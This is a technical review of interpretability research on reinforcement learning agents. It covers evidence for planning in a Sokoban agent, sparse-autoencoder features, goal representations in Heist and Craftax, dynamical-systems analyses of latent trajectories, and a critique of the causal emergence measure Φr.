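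To test the labels, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from the previous timestep and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The groups differ in size, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

They then changed activations to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the 2024 probes:

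| What they changed | Successful interventions |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |
| Two groups of next-action channels | 98.9% and 99.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues' conclusion that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation" is too strong for boxes, where the probe did nearly as well as the channels. The comparison also may not be entirely fair, because the probe figures come from the 2024 tests on hard levels, while the 2025 paper used medium levels unless it stated otherwise. The channels in the last row hold the action the agent is about to take, so changing them is close to changing the output directly, and their near-perfect scores are not evidence of a plan.

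The main advance over probing is to explain how the weights build the plan. Take a straight corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The first layers activate the "right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target. A set of weights that the paper calls a plan extension kernel then copies the activation one square forward, and another kernel copies it one square back. After one pass, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active, and after two passes the two segments meet. The real kernels can extend a path by several squares per tick. Other kernels turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, such as from "right" to "down". These kernels are weaker, so routes go straight until something stops them.

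Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the route, weakening it until another route can replace it. In one level, the researchers forced the activations at the relevant wall squares to be positive. The blocked route then persisted, and the decoded plan went through the wall.

When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and soon only the slightly stronger route stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "right" and "down" channels left both routes active.

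Understanding the weights also let the researchers repair a failure. In 2024, they had replaced the network's output layers with a small probe so that it could play on larger boards. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, but failed on larger ones however many thinking steps it had. In the 2025 study, they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.2, and the network solved such levels up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. The researchers analysed one trained network in detail, but found the same kinds of kernels in four others trained from different seeds.

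### Does the DRC search?

All three papers report that the DRC stores future pushes and uses them, but they differ on whether it searches. Bush and colleagues describe a bidirectional search. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Their evidence was that a probe for the value of each plan failed, and that thinking steps helped no more on levels where a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions than on other levels. A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found competing routes in the network and a mechanism for choosing between them.

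Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The 2024 probe looked for the total value of each complete route, but the mechanism found in 2025 only compares the strength of two directions at one square. Path activations behave somewhat like values, since targets raise them and walls lower them, but they don't reflect a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress competing routes. The 2025 paper describes exploiting this to make the agent take a longer route.

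Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The agent qualifies only if this local competition counts as reasoning about a goal. The weights that start each path also have boxes and targets built into them, so the activations contain no separate goal that one could swap for another.

### Sparse autoencoders and the Game of Hidden Rules

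The path channels were unusually easy to read. In most networks, each unit responds to several quantities. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a policy can represent more quantities than a layer has units, so each quantity is spread over several units. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these quantities. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Each entry in the list, called a feature, has its own direction in activation space.

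Training penalises both the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the sum of its feature values. Suppose the vector is (2, 1). The autoencoder could reconstruct it from features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) with values of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. A single feature along (0.89, 0.45) could reconstruct it with a value of 2.24. The second solution has a lower penalty, so combinations that occur often tend to get their own features.

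Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to an agent in the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to clear nine objects from a board by putting each into one of four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the correct bucket for each shape, and the two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket. For example, circles go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent is only told whether each move was accepted. If it tries one rule and switches when the first move fails, it makes half a mistake per board on average.

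The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and received up to eight earlier rounds as input. It learned first from example games and then by reinforcement learning. In the episodes Tan and colleagues show, it followed the try-and-switch strategy.

They then looked for features that matched the shape or bucket the agent was choosing. They kept every feature that was right at least 80% of the time when active, and treated the features for each shape or bucket as a group:

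| | Share of matching decisions in which the group was active | Share of the group's active decisions that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Buckets | 100% | 51.3% |

The perfect score for buckets overstates how specific the groups are, because each bucket's group was also active in many decisions about other buckets. With thousands of features to choose from, some will pass the 80% test by luck, especially if they are rarely active. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores from its features, which would encourage features that match actions.

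One feature was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. This move worked about half the time, as expected from an agent trying out a rule. But the feature describes the move the agent is making, and the study did not test whether changing the feature would change the agent's choice. The result shows that features can distinguish the steps of a strategy, but not that the agent has stored its next steps in advance.

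### Goals in Heist and Craftax

A goal is simpler to look for than a plan, since it specifies where the agent is going but not how it will get there. In the Procgen game Heist, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks, and reach a gem. Researchers trained a small convolutional PPO agent on this game, then replayed the same moves in a T-shaped maze four times, changing only the object at the end.

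Earlier work on a simpler maze game, where the only goal was a piece of cheese, had found channels that tracked the cheese. In Heist, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths. Over an episode, a channel's average activation followed almost the same curve for every object, shifted up or down. The correlations between the curves averaged 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. Sparse autoencoders didn't separate the objects either, which suggests that the sharing was not just due to individual units responding to several features.

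The researchers then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. It went for the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it go for the green key in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way around the maze with these altered activations.

Negative activations appear to mark areas the agent still has to visit. They fade as it collects each object, so raising all the activations imitates a later stage of the game. In a more direct test, the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. It did so whichever object was there, so the activations seem to mark places more than objects. Most of the results come from a single checkpoint.

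In Heist, a probe could identify the next object from the third layer with 99.3% accuracy, but that alone is not evidence of a stored goal, because the current image already shows which keys are left. *Searching for Goals* reports a similar problem in Craftax, a relative of Crafter. Probes for what a transformer agent was trying to do were very accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, since the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not redirect the agent.

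Changing the agent's weights did change its behaviour. *Searching for Goals* retrained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as killing cows, and transferred the most-changed weights back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to perform as well as the retrained copy. The paper interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, and finds no sign of long-term planning. An agent can therefore behave as if it has a goal without storing that goal in its activations.

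### When does a predictable action count as a plan?

Sokoban has no randomness, and the trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action. The board and the agent's current memory therefore determine the rest of the episode, whether or not the agent plans. A powerful enough probe could calculate this by itself, in effect by playing the game. The probes of Bush and colleagues were far too small to do so, and the observation baselines show that the network had done most of the computation needed for the predictions. But the baselines don't show whether that computation was planning.

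An agent's future can be predictable even if the agent has no plan. For example, if an agent always walks right until it reaches a wall and then turns down, and one of its activations is the distance to the wall, a probe on that activation can predict the turn many steps ahead. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that the hidden states of foraging agents predicted their positions better than chance up to 50 to 100 timesteps into the future, and describes this as support for planning. The same hidden states also predicted past positions equally far back, and the agents often returned to where they had started. Memory and regular habits might therefore account for much of the result.

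Interventions show that the policy uses the information a probe has found, but they don't rule out a reflex. If we set the wall-follower's distance to zero, it turns down at once, as the probe would predict. In Heist, erasing the marks in three arms redirected the agent every time, which can be explained without assuming a plan. The "never" changes in Sokoban may have worked partly in the same way, by making some squares unattractive.

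The better evidence for planning is that the stored route changes while the board stays the same, and that it changes for reasons connected with the route's consequences. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), which uses the Sokoban result as a test case for automated research, includes both points in its checklist. The plan should improve from tick to tick, and the agent should revise a route that is blocked or worse than another. The DRC meets both criteria, while the wall-follower meets neither. In the level with the forced wall activations, the researchers could stop the DRC from revising its route by removing the signal that the route was blocked.

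## What do latent trajectories look like when policy and environment are analysed together?

While the DRC stood still in Sokoban, its memory kept changing even though the board stayed the same, so the changes must have come from the network. In most tasks, the observation also changes at every timestep, so a latent trajectory may reflect the network, the environment or how they affect each other. To separate these, researchers treat a rollout as a dynamical system, a set of variables with a rule that determines their next values from their current ones. Their findings depend on whether the system includes the environment or only the network.

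### Whose dynamics does a latent trajectory show?

A feed-forward network has no dynamics of its own. Al Mubasher and Awad's survey of neural computation, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), calls such a network static because it carries no internal state from one input to the next.

Suppose a cart's distance from the centre, s, grows by 10% per step if the agent does nothing. The policy has a single latent unit, z = 2s, and the head outputs the action −0.25z, which equals −0.5s. The next distance is 1.1s − 0.5s = 0.6s, so s and z both shrink by 40% per step. If the same network acts in an environment where s would otherwise grow by 60% per step, the next distance is 1.6s − 0.5s = 1.1s, and z grows by 10% per step. The latent trajectory shrinks towards zero in the first environment and keeps growing in the second, although the weights are identical. Any measure of how z changes over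 time, including Φr, therefore describes the policy and the environment together.

A recurrent policy's hidden state h has its own dynamics, since it can keep changing while the observation stays constant. But h also changes in response to observations, which depend on the agent's earlier actions.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, show that a network's weights can be misleading when studied alone. They trained a recurrent network to push a mass to a target and hold it there. The network received the mass's position but not its velocity. They then described the mass and the network as one system, with a single matrix that maps the current position, velocity and hidden state to their next values. If an eigenvalue of this matrix has a magnitude above 1, some small deviations grow.

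Early in training, the network pushes the mass back in proportion to its distance from the target. In a simplified linear version, Ger and Barak set the recurrent weights to zero at this stage, because training has hardly changed them yet. The network then has no memory at all, but the main eigenvalues of the joint system are

1 ± √σ

where σ measures the overlap between the network's input and output weights. Training makes σ slightly negative. For σ = −0.04, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, and their size is √1.04, or about 1.02. The imaginary part means that the mass swings back and forth, and the size means that the swings grow, by a factor of about 2.7 over an episode of 50 steps. The hidden state swings too, although nothing in the recurrent weights could produce an oscillation.

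Learning then plateaued until the network had learned to infer the velocity and the joint eigenvalues fell below 1 in magnitude. Ger and Barak also trained an identical network without the environment, by having it imitate another network's responses to random inputs. Partway through training, its error on the real task rose sharply, even though its imitation was improving.

### Fixed points in a network studied alone

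A fixed point is a state that a system stays in unless disturbed. An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories converge towards. A pendulum with friction has two fixed points, hanging down and balanced upright, but only the first is an attractor.

A limit cycle is a closed loop of states with no other closed loops right next to it. A clock pendulum follows an attracting limit cycle, because the clockwork brings it back to the same swing after a small push. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its path, but a push moves it permanently to a larger or smaller swing, so its path is not a limit cycle.

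Researchers were looking for such structures in recurrent networks before they applied the idea to policies. Running a network until it settles will find attractors but miss unstable fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, found both kinds by minimising

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

where F(x) is the direction and speed in which the network's state x is moving. The function q is zero only at fixed points. Where it has a small minimum above zero, the network passes through slowly. Near either kind of point, a linear approximation describes the motion, and its eigenvalues show which directions are stable.

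Sussillo and Barak tested this on a network of 1,000 units that had to store three bits. Each bit had an input that was usually zero but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and an output that had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. They searched for fixed points from 600 recorded states and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and 16 were saddle points that were stable in every direction but one. When they gradually increased the strength of a pulse, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle until the network switched to the new memory, so the saddle lay on the boundary between the two memories.

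The method needs a constant input, which suits the memory task because the input there is zero most of the time and the network settles between pulses. A policy, however, receives a new observation at every step, and a fixed point that exists for one observation may disappear with the next. The same observation may also never last long enough for the network to get near that point.

### Cycles in recurrent policies

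In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, the researchers instead analysed the joint state

x = (s, h)

where s is the state of the environment and h is the policy's hidden state. They varied three parts of the set-up:

- The tasks were 10-by-10 mazes, in which the agent observed only the 3-by-3 area around it, and Procgen games such as CoinRun, Heist and Jumper.
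- The training method was PPO or evolution strategies, which tries many randomly altered copies of a network and moves the weights towards the more successful ones.
- The network was a simple recurrent network, a GRU or Mamba, a newer design that also carries a state from step to step.

The agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. At the end of each episode, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had found out about the layout. After a few episodes, it usually settled on one route and repeated it.

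From then on, the hidden state also followed a closed loop. In the cycles that the researchers checked in the full hidden space, h ended each loop within about 0.00001 of where it had started, so the loop was not an artefact of plotting in two dimensions. When they disturbed the agent's position or its hidden state, the trajectory usually returned to the loop.

To measure this stability, they ran two copies of the joint system that differed by a tiny disturbance. If δ is the distance between the copies, the finite-time Lyapunov indicator over K steps is

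λ = 1/(K − 1) × sum over the K steps of ln(next δ / current δ)

The copies converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. The intermediate distances cancel in the sum, so λ depends only on the first and last distances. For example, if the distance falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ over 1,000 steps, λ is ln(0.0001) / 999, or about −0.009.

The researchers plotted λ over 1,000 steps for three combinations of network, training method and environment: a GRU trained with evolution strategies on mazes, and a GRU and a Mamba network, each trained with PPO on Jumper. λ was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for networks with random weights.

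This comparison has two weaknesses. Disturbances also die out in a random recurrent network with small enough weights, so the sign of λ in the baseline depends on how large the initial weights were. In a maze where the agent moves in whole squares, a tiny change to h will rarely change the agent's direction, so both copies usually visit the same squares and receive the same observations. In that case, λ measures how quickly a disturbance dies out within the network, not whether the agent corrects errors by acting on its environment.

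The researchers also examined the network of one maze agent at 50 points along its cycle. They treated the hidden state as changing continuously and found that every eigenvalue had a negative real part, which they took to mean that disturbances shrink everywhere on the cycle. But this test is too weak for a network that updates in discrete steps. If each update multiplied a disturbance by −1.5, the disturbance would grow by half at every step, yet the corresponding eigenvalue in the continuous version would be −2.5, which passes the test.

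### Do the repeated episodes impose the cycles?

An agent that starts in the same place and takes the same route receives the same sequence of observations in every episode. This alone can produce a cycle in the hidden state. Take a network with one hidden number and the rule

next h = 0.5h + observation

If the observations alternate between 1 and 0, h ends up alternating between 1.33 and 0.67, whatever its starting value. The researchers prove more generally that a repeating input leads to a single cycle with the same period if every update brings any two hidden states in a region closer together by at least a fixed factor and the trajectories stay in that region.

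They answer this objection by arguing that resets don't guarantee repeated observations, because the agent must also keep choosing the same route. Its hidden state therefore has to produce the actions that lead to its next observations. To test for this, they recorded the observations from one successful route and repeatedly fed them to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. After 1,000 steps, they kept the trajectories that had closed into a loop and whose actions matched the original route.

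Most of the loops failed the second condition. The researchers call these ghost orbits, because they are stable only while someone feeds in the recording. In the real maze, the agent would take a different action and the observations would change. Some loops passed, but only in trained networks.

This shows that a trained network can sustain its cycle without the recording. It is weaker evidence that the cycle is more than a side effect of solving the maze, because any policy that reliably repeats a route and gradually forgets disturbances would pass the test. A random network was bound to fail because it can't solve the maze.

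The ghost orbits may be the more interesting result. The one-number network has only one cycle for a given sequence of observations, so its earlier history eventually stops affecting its state. The trained network had many cycles, and its starting state determined which one it entered. In a network like this, the effects of small disturbances can fade while the orbit it is in still preserves a lasting memory.

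The exceptions fit the view that repeated observations drive the cycles. In the Procgen games Bossfight and Bigfish, the hidden state often took much longer to settle after a disturbance. Both games have many moving enemies or fish that the agent does not control, so its observations repeat less exactly. The researchers expect that tasks without episodes might lead to fixed points or chaos instead of cycles.

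Repetitive behaviour can also produce cycles without resets. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and an LSTM. As it walked, the LSTM's state followed a roughly elliptical loop, which stretched as the commanded speed rose from 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second. Rush and colleagues call an earlier finding of cyclic activity in a walking robot's network unsurprising, since walking is cyclic. The z of a feed-forward walker would also trace a loop, because the legs keep returning to similar positions.

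### Do different cycles match different routes?

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* also examines whether similar behaviours have similar cycles. It represents each route as a grid of numbers that are highest on the route and fall with distance from it. It represents each cycle by its centre, the average hidden state over the loop.

They compared the hidden-state numbers with the grid numbers using canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With 20,000 samples per set-up, all of the first ten pairs had correlations above 0.7 in the trained agents.

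As a control, the researchers generated random hidden states and adjusted each one to produce the same action as the trained agent. In 10,000 such artificial cycles, the correlations collapsed after the third pair, so matching the actions alone does not explain the result.

But the control removed the observations as well as the learning. Different routes produce different observations, which would affect the average hidden state of even an untrained recurrent network. A fairer baseline would be to feed the trained agent's observations to an untrained network and calculate the same correlations.

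The distances between cycles also correlated with the distances between routes, with coefficients of 0.95 for Mamba on mazes, 0.85 for Mamba on Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU on Jumper, all trained with PPO. Each cycle was reduced to its centre, so these correlations reflect the cycles' positions but not their shapes.

The injection test described earlier, which cut the typical settling time from about 250 steps to 50, provides better evidence that the policy uses these directions. Keeping only the most strongly correlated directions still gave the full reduction. When the researchers randomised those directions and kept the rest, the settling time rose back to about 250 steps.

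Unlike most tests of behavioural modes, this test changed the latent without moving the agent. It covered only the GRU trained with evolution strategies on mazes, and it shows that these directions encode the agent's information about the route. Whether the agent needs a cycle remains open, because inserting the same information in any other form would also let the agent skip exploration.

### Policies without memory

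The same study suggests that attracting cycles help explain why recurrent policies cope better with disturbances and new levels than feed-forward ones. However, it compared trained recurrent networks with untrained ones, not with trained feed-forward policies. Other studies show that feed-forward policies can also converge, depending on the task and the reward.

Young and Pugeault (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treating each trained agent and its environment as a single system. A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run counterpart of the finite-time indicator. They started simulations 0.0001 apart and followed them for 1,000 steps, regularly bringing them close together again to keep the separation small enough to measure.

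With SAC and TD3, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative in three simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, so nearby trajectories converged. In four tasks with simulated walkers and runners, it was positive for every algorithm tested. Nearby trajectories separated but stayed within a limited range of states, which is the usual sign of chaos. In one example, changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees visibly changed its motion after about 50 steps. When the agent took no actions, the exponent was zero, so the policies caused both the convergence and the chaos.

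The reward may explain the difference. The simple tasks reward the agent for staying in one place, which restricts every part of the state. A walking reward may depend only on the torso's height, angle and speed, leaving the limbs free to drift apart. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) tested this idea by training each agent further with a new reward for staying close to its own best rollout and moving along it.

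| | Walker Walk: exponent | Walker Walk: reward | Humanoid Walk: exponent | Humanoid Walk: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.066 | 976 | 0.192 | 920 |
| SAC, trained further | 0.005 | 974 | 0.003 | 940 |
| PPO | 0.046 | 961 | 0.012 | 28 |
| PPO, trained further | 0.053 | 904 | 0.005 | 4 |

If these are rates per timestep, a small difference between SAC's trajectories in Humanoid Walk originally doubled about every 4 steps, and after further training only about every 200, while the rewards hardly changed. PPO benefited much less. Its low exponents in Humanoid Walk don't indicate a good policy, because its rewards were so low that the robot was hardly walking, and trajectories diverge little once the robot has fallen over.

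The remaining exponents of 0.003 to 0.005 in the SAC agents are close to zero, which is the largest exponent of an attracting limit cycle. On such a cycle, a walker that is slightly ahead in its stride stays slightly ahead, so a disturbance along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks. The maze agents could have negative exponents because they move in whole squares, so a tiny disturbance cannot put them slightly ahead. A change of reward therefore brought the SAC agents, which have no memory, close to stable, repetitive motion.

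### Do reinforcement and supervised learning lead to different dynamics?

The training method can also affect the dynamics of the network itself. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks of 250 units on a task from neuroscience. Each network received two noisy signals and a cue showing which one mattered. After a delay, it had to report whether that signal was positive or negative. Some networks learned from rewards through PPO, and others from the correct answers through supervised learning. Training stopped once a network reached 95% accuracy.

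Kononov and colleagues then held the signals constant for much longer than in training and waited for the network to settle. Under supervised learning, it nearly always settled at a fixed point. Under reinforcement learning, it often settled into a quasi-periodic oscillation, which combines rhythms that never line up exactly, so the state never exactly repeats. This was most common when the signals were weak and therefore ambiguous, but the final decision corresponded to one of two fixed points. They call this combination a hybrid system.

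Because the input was constant, the network must have produced these oscillations itself, unlike the cycles in the mazes. Its outputs did not affect the signals it received, so the oscillations are not evidence about a feedback loop through the environment.

Kononov and colleagues think the oscillations help the network weigh evidence, but acknowledge that they might be a by-product, because no one has yet suppressed them to see whether accuracy falls. Larger initial weights made the oscillations much more common under reinforcement learning but had little effect under supervised learning, so PPO may simply have left more of the network's random initial dynamics in place. Kononov and colleagues compared only one algorithm of each type on two versions of a single task, so the difference may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

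### SALSA-RL: building a latent that is easy to analyse

Instead of searching for structure in an existing latent, Li and Maulik (2026), in *SALSA-RL*, design one whose dynamics are simple to calculate. An encoder turns the agent's previous action into a vector z. The policy network receives the state s and outputs a matrix A(s), which determines the next latent:

next z = z + A(s)z

A decoder then turns the new z into the next action. If z were a single number, A = −0.3 would shrink it by 30% per step, and A = 0.2 would make it grow by 20%. For a longer vector, the largest eigenvalue of I + A(s), where I is the identity matrix, plays the same role as 1 + A. Li and Maulik can calculate it for any state, including states the agent has not visited.

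In Pendulum, this value was above 1 while the agent swung the pole up and below 1 once the pole was upright. In CartPole, it stayed close to 1, as the agent kept making small corrections. In a version of LunarLander where the task was to hover, it rose several steps before a crash, while the lander's movement still looked normal. But only one of the four flights that Li and Maulik plot ended in a crash, and they note that values above 1 are normal during parts of a walking cycle.

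Li and Maulik state that this measures how regular the policy's actions are, not whether the policy and environment are stable together. A motor command that settles smoothly to a constant value counts as stable even if it makes the robot fall over.

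## Does causal emergence in the latent layer predict how well an agent will learn?

Φr also measures how a latent changes over time. It is how much the layer as a whole predicts about its own future beyond what its parts predict. Pigozzi and Levin's causally emergent alignment hypothesis is that Φr changes in line with the reward in successful agents, and that its early values predict the final reward. Their data support the weaker claim that early Φr carries some information about the final reward, though several ordinary measures together usually carry more.

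The idea comes from biology. Pigozzi and Levin found in an earlier study with Goldstein that Φr rose in simulated gene networks after a form of Pavlovian conditioning. Before that, *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) reported that a related measure rose as simulated agents evolved to perform better, though it tested only one task.

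### The whole and its parts

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) provides the definition behind Φr. A system shows causal emergence if its complete present state predicts something about its future that no part predicts on its own. In downward causation, the whole predicts the future of individual parts. In causal decoupling, the whole predicts a future property of the whole that no single part reveals.

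Two units that are each on or off at random are enough to show both. Suppose unit 1 will be on at the next step if the two units match now and off if they differ, while unit 2 is set at random. The present state of either unit alone doesn't help predict unit 1's next state, but the two states together determine it, so the pair has 1 bit of downward causation.

For causal decoupling, suppose instead that a matching pair always leads to another matching pair and a mismatched pair to another mismatched pair, with the specific pair chosen at random. Knowing the present state of both units then doesn't help predict the next state of either unit alone, but it does tell us whether they will match, which is again 1 bit of information. If the rule holds only 90% of the time, this falls to 0.53 bits.

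"Causal" may mean only "predictive" here. Rosas and colleagues designed the theory to work with data from passive observation. With such data, a falling barometer would count as having causal power over a storm because it predicts the storm, even though it doesn't cause it.

The result also depends on how we divide the system into parts. We could describe the second system by two other variables, whether the units match and whether unit 1 is on. The first variable predicts its own future value, and because it is now one of the parts, the emergence disappears. Rosas and colleagues therefore define emergence only relative to a chosen division of the system.

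Other measures are also called causal emergence. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) lists three families, based on effective information, partial information decomposition and dynamical independence. Φr belongs to the second family, so results about the other two may not hold for it.

### From 64 units to two averages

To calculate Φr for a test episode, Pigozzi and Levin first bring each unit's activations closer to a normal distribution, as described earlier, and standardise them. For every pair of units, they then correlate one unit's activation with the other's activation one step later. They convert each correlation ρ to mutual information using the formula −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

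The next step is to divide the 64 units into two groups that share as little information as possible. There are about 9 billion billion ways to do this, so Pigozzi and Levin use a shortcut. They treat the units as a network in which the strength of each link is the mutual information between the two units it connects. They then calculate the network's graph Laplacian, a matrix with each unit's total link strength on the diagonal and the negatives of the individual link strengths everywhere else. The signs of the entries in the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, assign the units to the two groups.

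If four units have links of strength 1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and all other links have a strength of 0.1, the Fiedler vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which separates the first two units from the last two. The method comes from Toker and Sommer (2019), *Information integration in large brain networks*. It found the best division, or one close to it, in most but not all of the signals for which they could calculate the best division.

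Pigozzi and Levin then average the units within each group, which reduces the 64 units to two numbers per timestep, A and B. The rest of the calculation uses only A and B.

The last step sorts the information that A and B carry about their next values into categories. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (Tolle, Luppi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with two witnesses who have seen an animal. Both saw it swim, which is redundant information. Only one saw a beak and only the other saw fur, which is unique information. Concluding that it was a platypus requires both reports, so that information is synergistic.

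Two variables therefore carry four kinds of information: redundant, unique to A, unique to B, and synergistic. Integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, applies these categories to both the present and the future. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms, one for each combination of present and future kind (*Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, 2025). Causal decoupling is the term that is synergistic in both the present and the future. Downward causation consists of the three terms that are synergistic in the present but redundant, unique to A, or unique to B in the future.

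By the definition in their paper, Pigozzi and Levin's measure should be the sum of these four terms. However, Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, adapted their code and describes a Φr with nine terms. The other five cover information that passes from one half to the other or from the halves to the whole. The nine terms are what remains of the 16 after removing everything that either half predicts about itself:

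Φr = I(whole; next whole) − I(A; next A) − I(B; next B) + R

R is the information that both halves share at both moments. The formula adds it back because the two subtractions remove it twice. An older measure of integrated information omits R and can be negative, as it was in several sets of brain recordings in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026).

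The calculation gives a value for every timestep, and Pigozzi and Levin take the median over the episode.

### What a high Φr can mean

Suppose that A and B are two readings of the same slowly changing signal, such as a pendulum's angle, and that each has its own random noise as strong as the signal. Neither half influences the other. Let the signal have a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next. Because of the noise, each half predicts itself with a correlation of only 0.495, which is worth 0.14 nats. The average of the two readings is less noisy and predicts itself with a correlation of 0.66, worth 0.29 nats. If we take R to be the smallest amount of information between either half now and either half next, it is also 0.14, and

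Φr = 0.29 − 0.14 − 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.15 nats

With a faster signal, whose step-to-step correlation is 0.5, Φr is only 0.03 nats. Two halves can therefore have a positive Φr just because they are noisy copies of one signal, and the value rises as the signal slows down. In a feed-forward policy, which has no dynamics of its own, such a signal has to come from the environment.

The example also needed a rule for R. Researchers have proposed several. The theory of Rosas and colleagues does not depend on which rule is chosen, but the value of Φr does. Pigozzi and Levin's paper does not name the rule they used.

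Averaging can also erase a signal. Mutual information ignores the sign of a correlation, so two units with a correlation of −0.9 are linked as strongly as two with +0.9 and tend to end up in the same half. If 16 units in a half follow the pendulum's angle and the other 16 follow its negative, the average of the half is always zero.

In a tanh layer, these signs are arbitrary. If the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are flipped, its activation changes sign but every action stays the same. The links between units and the division into halves also stay the same, but the average of the half containing that unit changes, so Φr can change too. Standardising the activations removes the rescaling problem described earlier for ReLU units, but it doesn't remove this dependence on sign.

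The correlation formula fails to detect even the examples that define the concept. If we code "on" as 1 and "off" as −1 in the downward-causation example, the next value of unit 1 is the product of the two present values. Its correlation with each of them is zero, so the estimate is zero instead of 1 bit. The method can detect cases more like the pendulum example, in which two noisy variables predict better together than apart.

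Kaplanis, Mediano and Rosas, in *Learning Causally Emergent Representations*, propose training a network to find an emergent variable instead of fixing one in advance. Their method recovered the correct values in a synthetic dataset. A similar approach could in principle work on all 64 units without averaging them first.

### Does Φr change in line with the reward?

Pigozzi and Levin trained 240 agents for a million timesteps each, with ten seeds for every combination of six environments, two algorithms and two architectures (feed-forward and recurrent).

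The paper is inconsistent about how often activations were recorded. It states an interval of 5,000 steps, which would give about 200 checkpoints per agent, but its total of 50,400 test episodes corresponds to 21 checkpoints per agent with ten episodes each. An interval of 50,000 steps would fit that total if the first checkpoint came before training. The "early" data used for prediction, from the first 200,000 steps, would then consist of only about five checkpoints per agent.

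To compare Φr with the reward, Pigozzi and Levin calculated what they call reward alignment. They summarised a series of Φr values with descriptors such as its standard deviation, slope, number of peaks and range. (The paper announces seven descriptors and lists eight.) They reduced the descriptors to a point e in two dimensions and fitted a linear model that predicts the reward from e. The model's weights w point in the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest. The global alignment is the cosine of the angle between w and the overall change in e from start to end:

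global alignment = w · (e at end − e at start) / (length of w × length of the change)

For example, if w is (3, 4) and e changes by (4, 3), the alignment is 24 / 25 = 0.96. The local alignment is the average of this cosine over all single steps.

| Environment | Global alignment | Local alignment |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 | 0.00 |
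| Ant | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Crafter | −0.95 | 0.00 |

Pigozzi and Levin interpret this to mean that the latent representation reorganises slowly as the agent learns, while the step-by-step changes are noisy or cancel out. They suggest that Crafter's score may be negative because the agent explores for longer early in training.

The scores may not describe training. The paper defines the series as one value per timestep of an episode, but treating the scores as evidence about learning requires values from successive checkpoints. One descriptor averages the series over intervals of 100 points, which would make no sense for a series of 21 checkpoints. Perhaps Pigozzi and Levin calculated the descriptors from the Φr values within each test episode, then compared them across checkpoints. If they instead compared the start and end of single episodes, the scores would not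 be evidence about learning.

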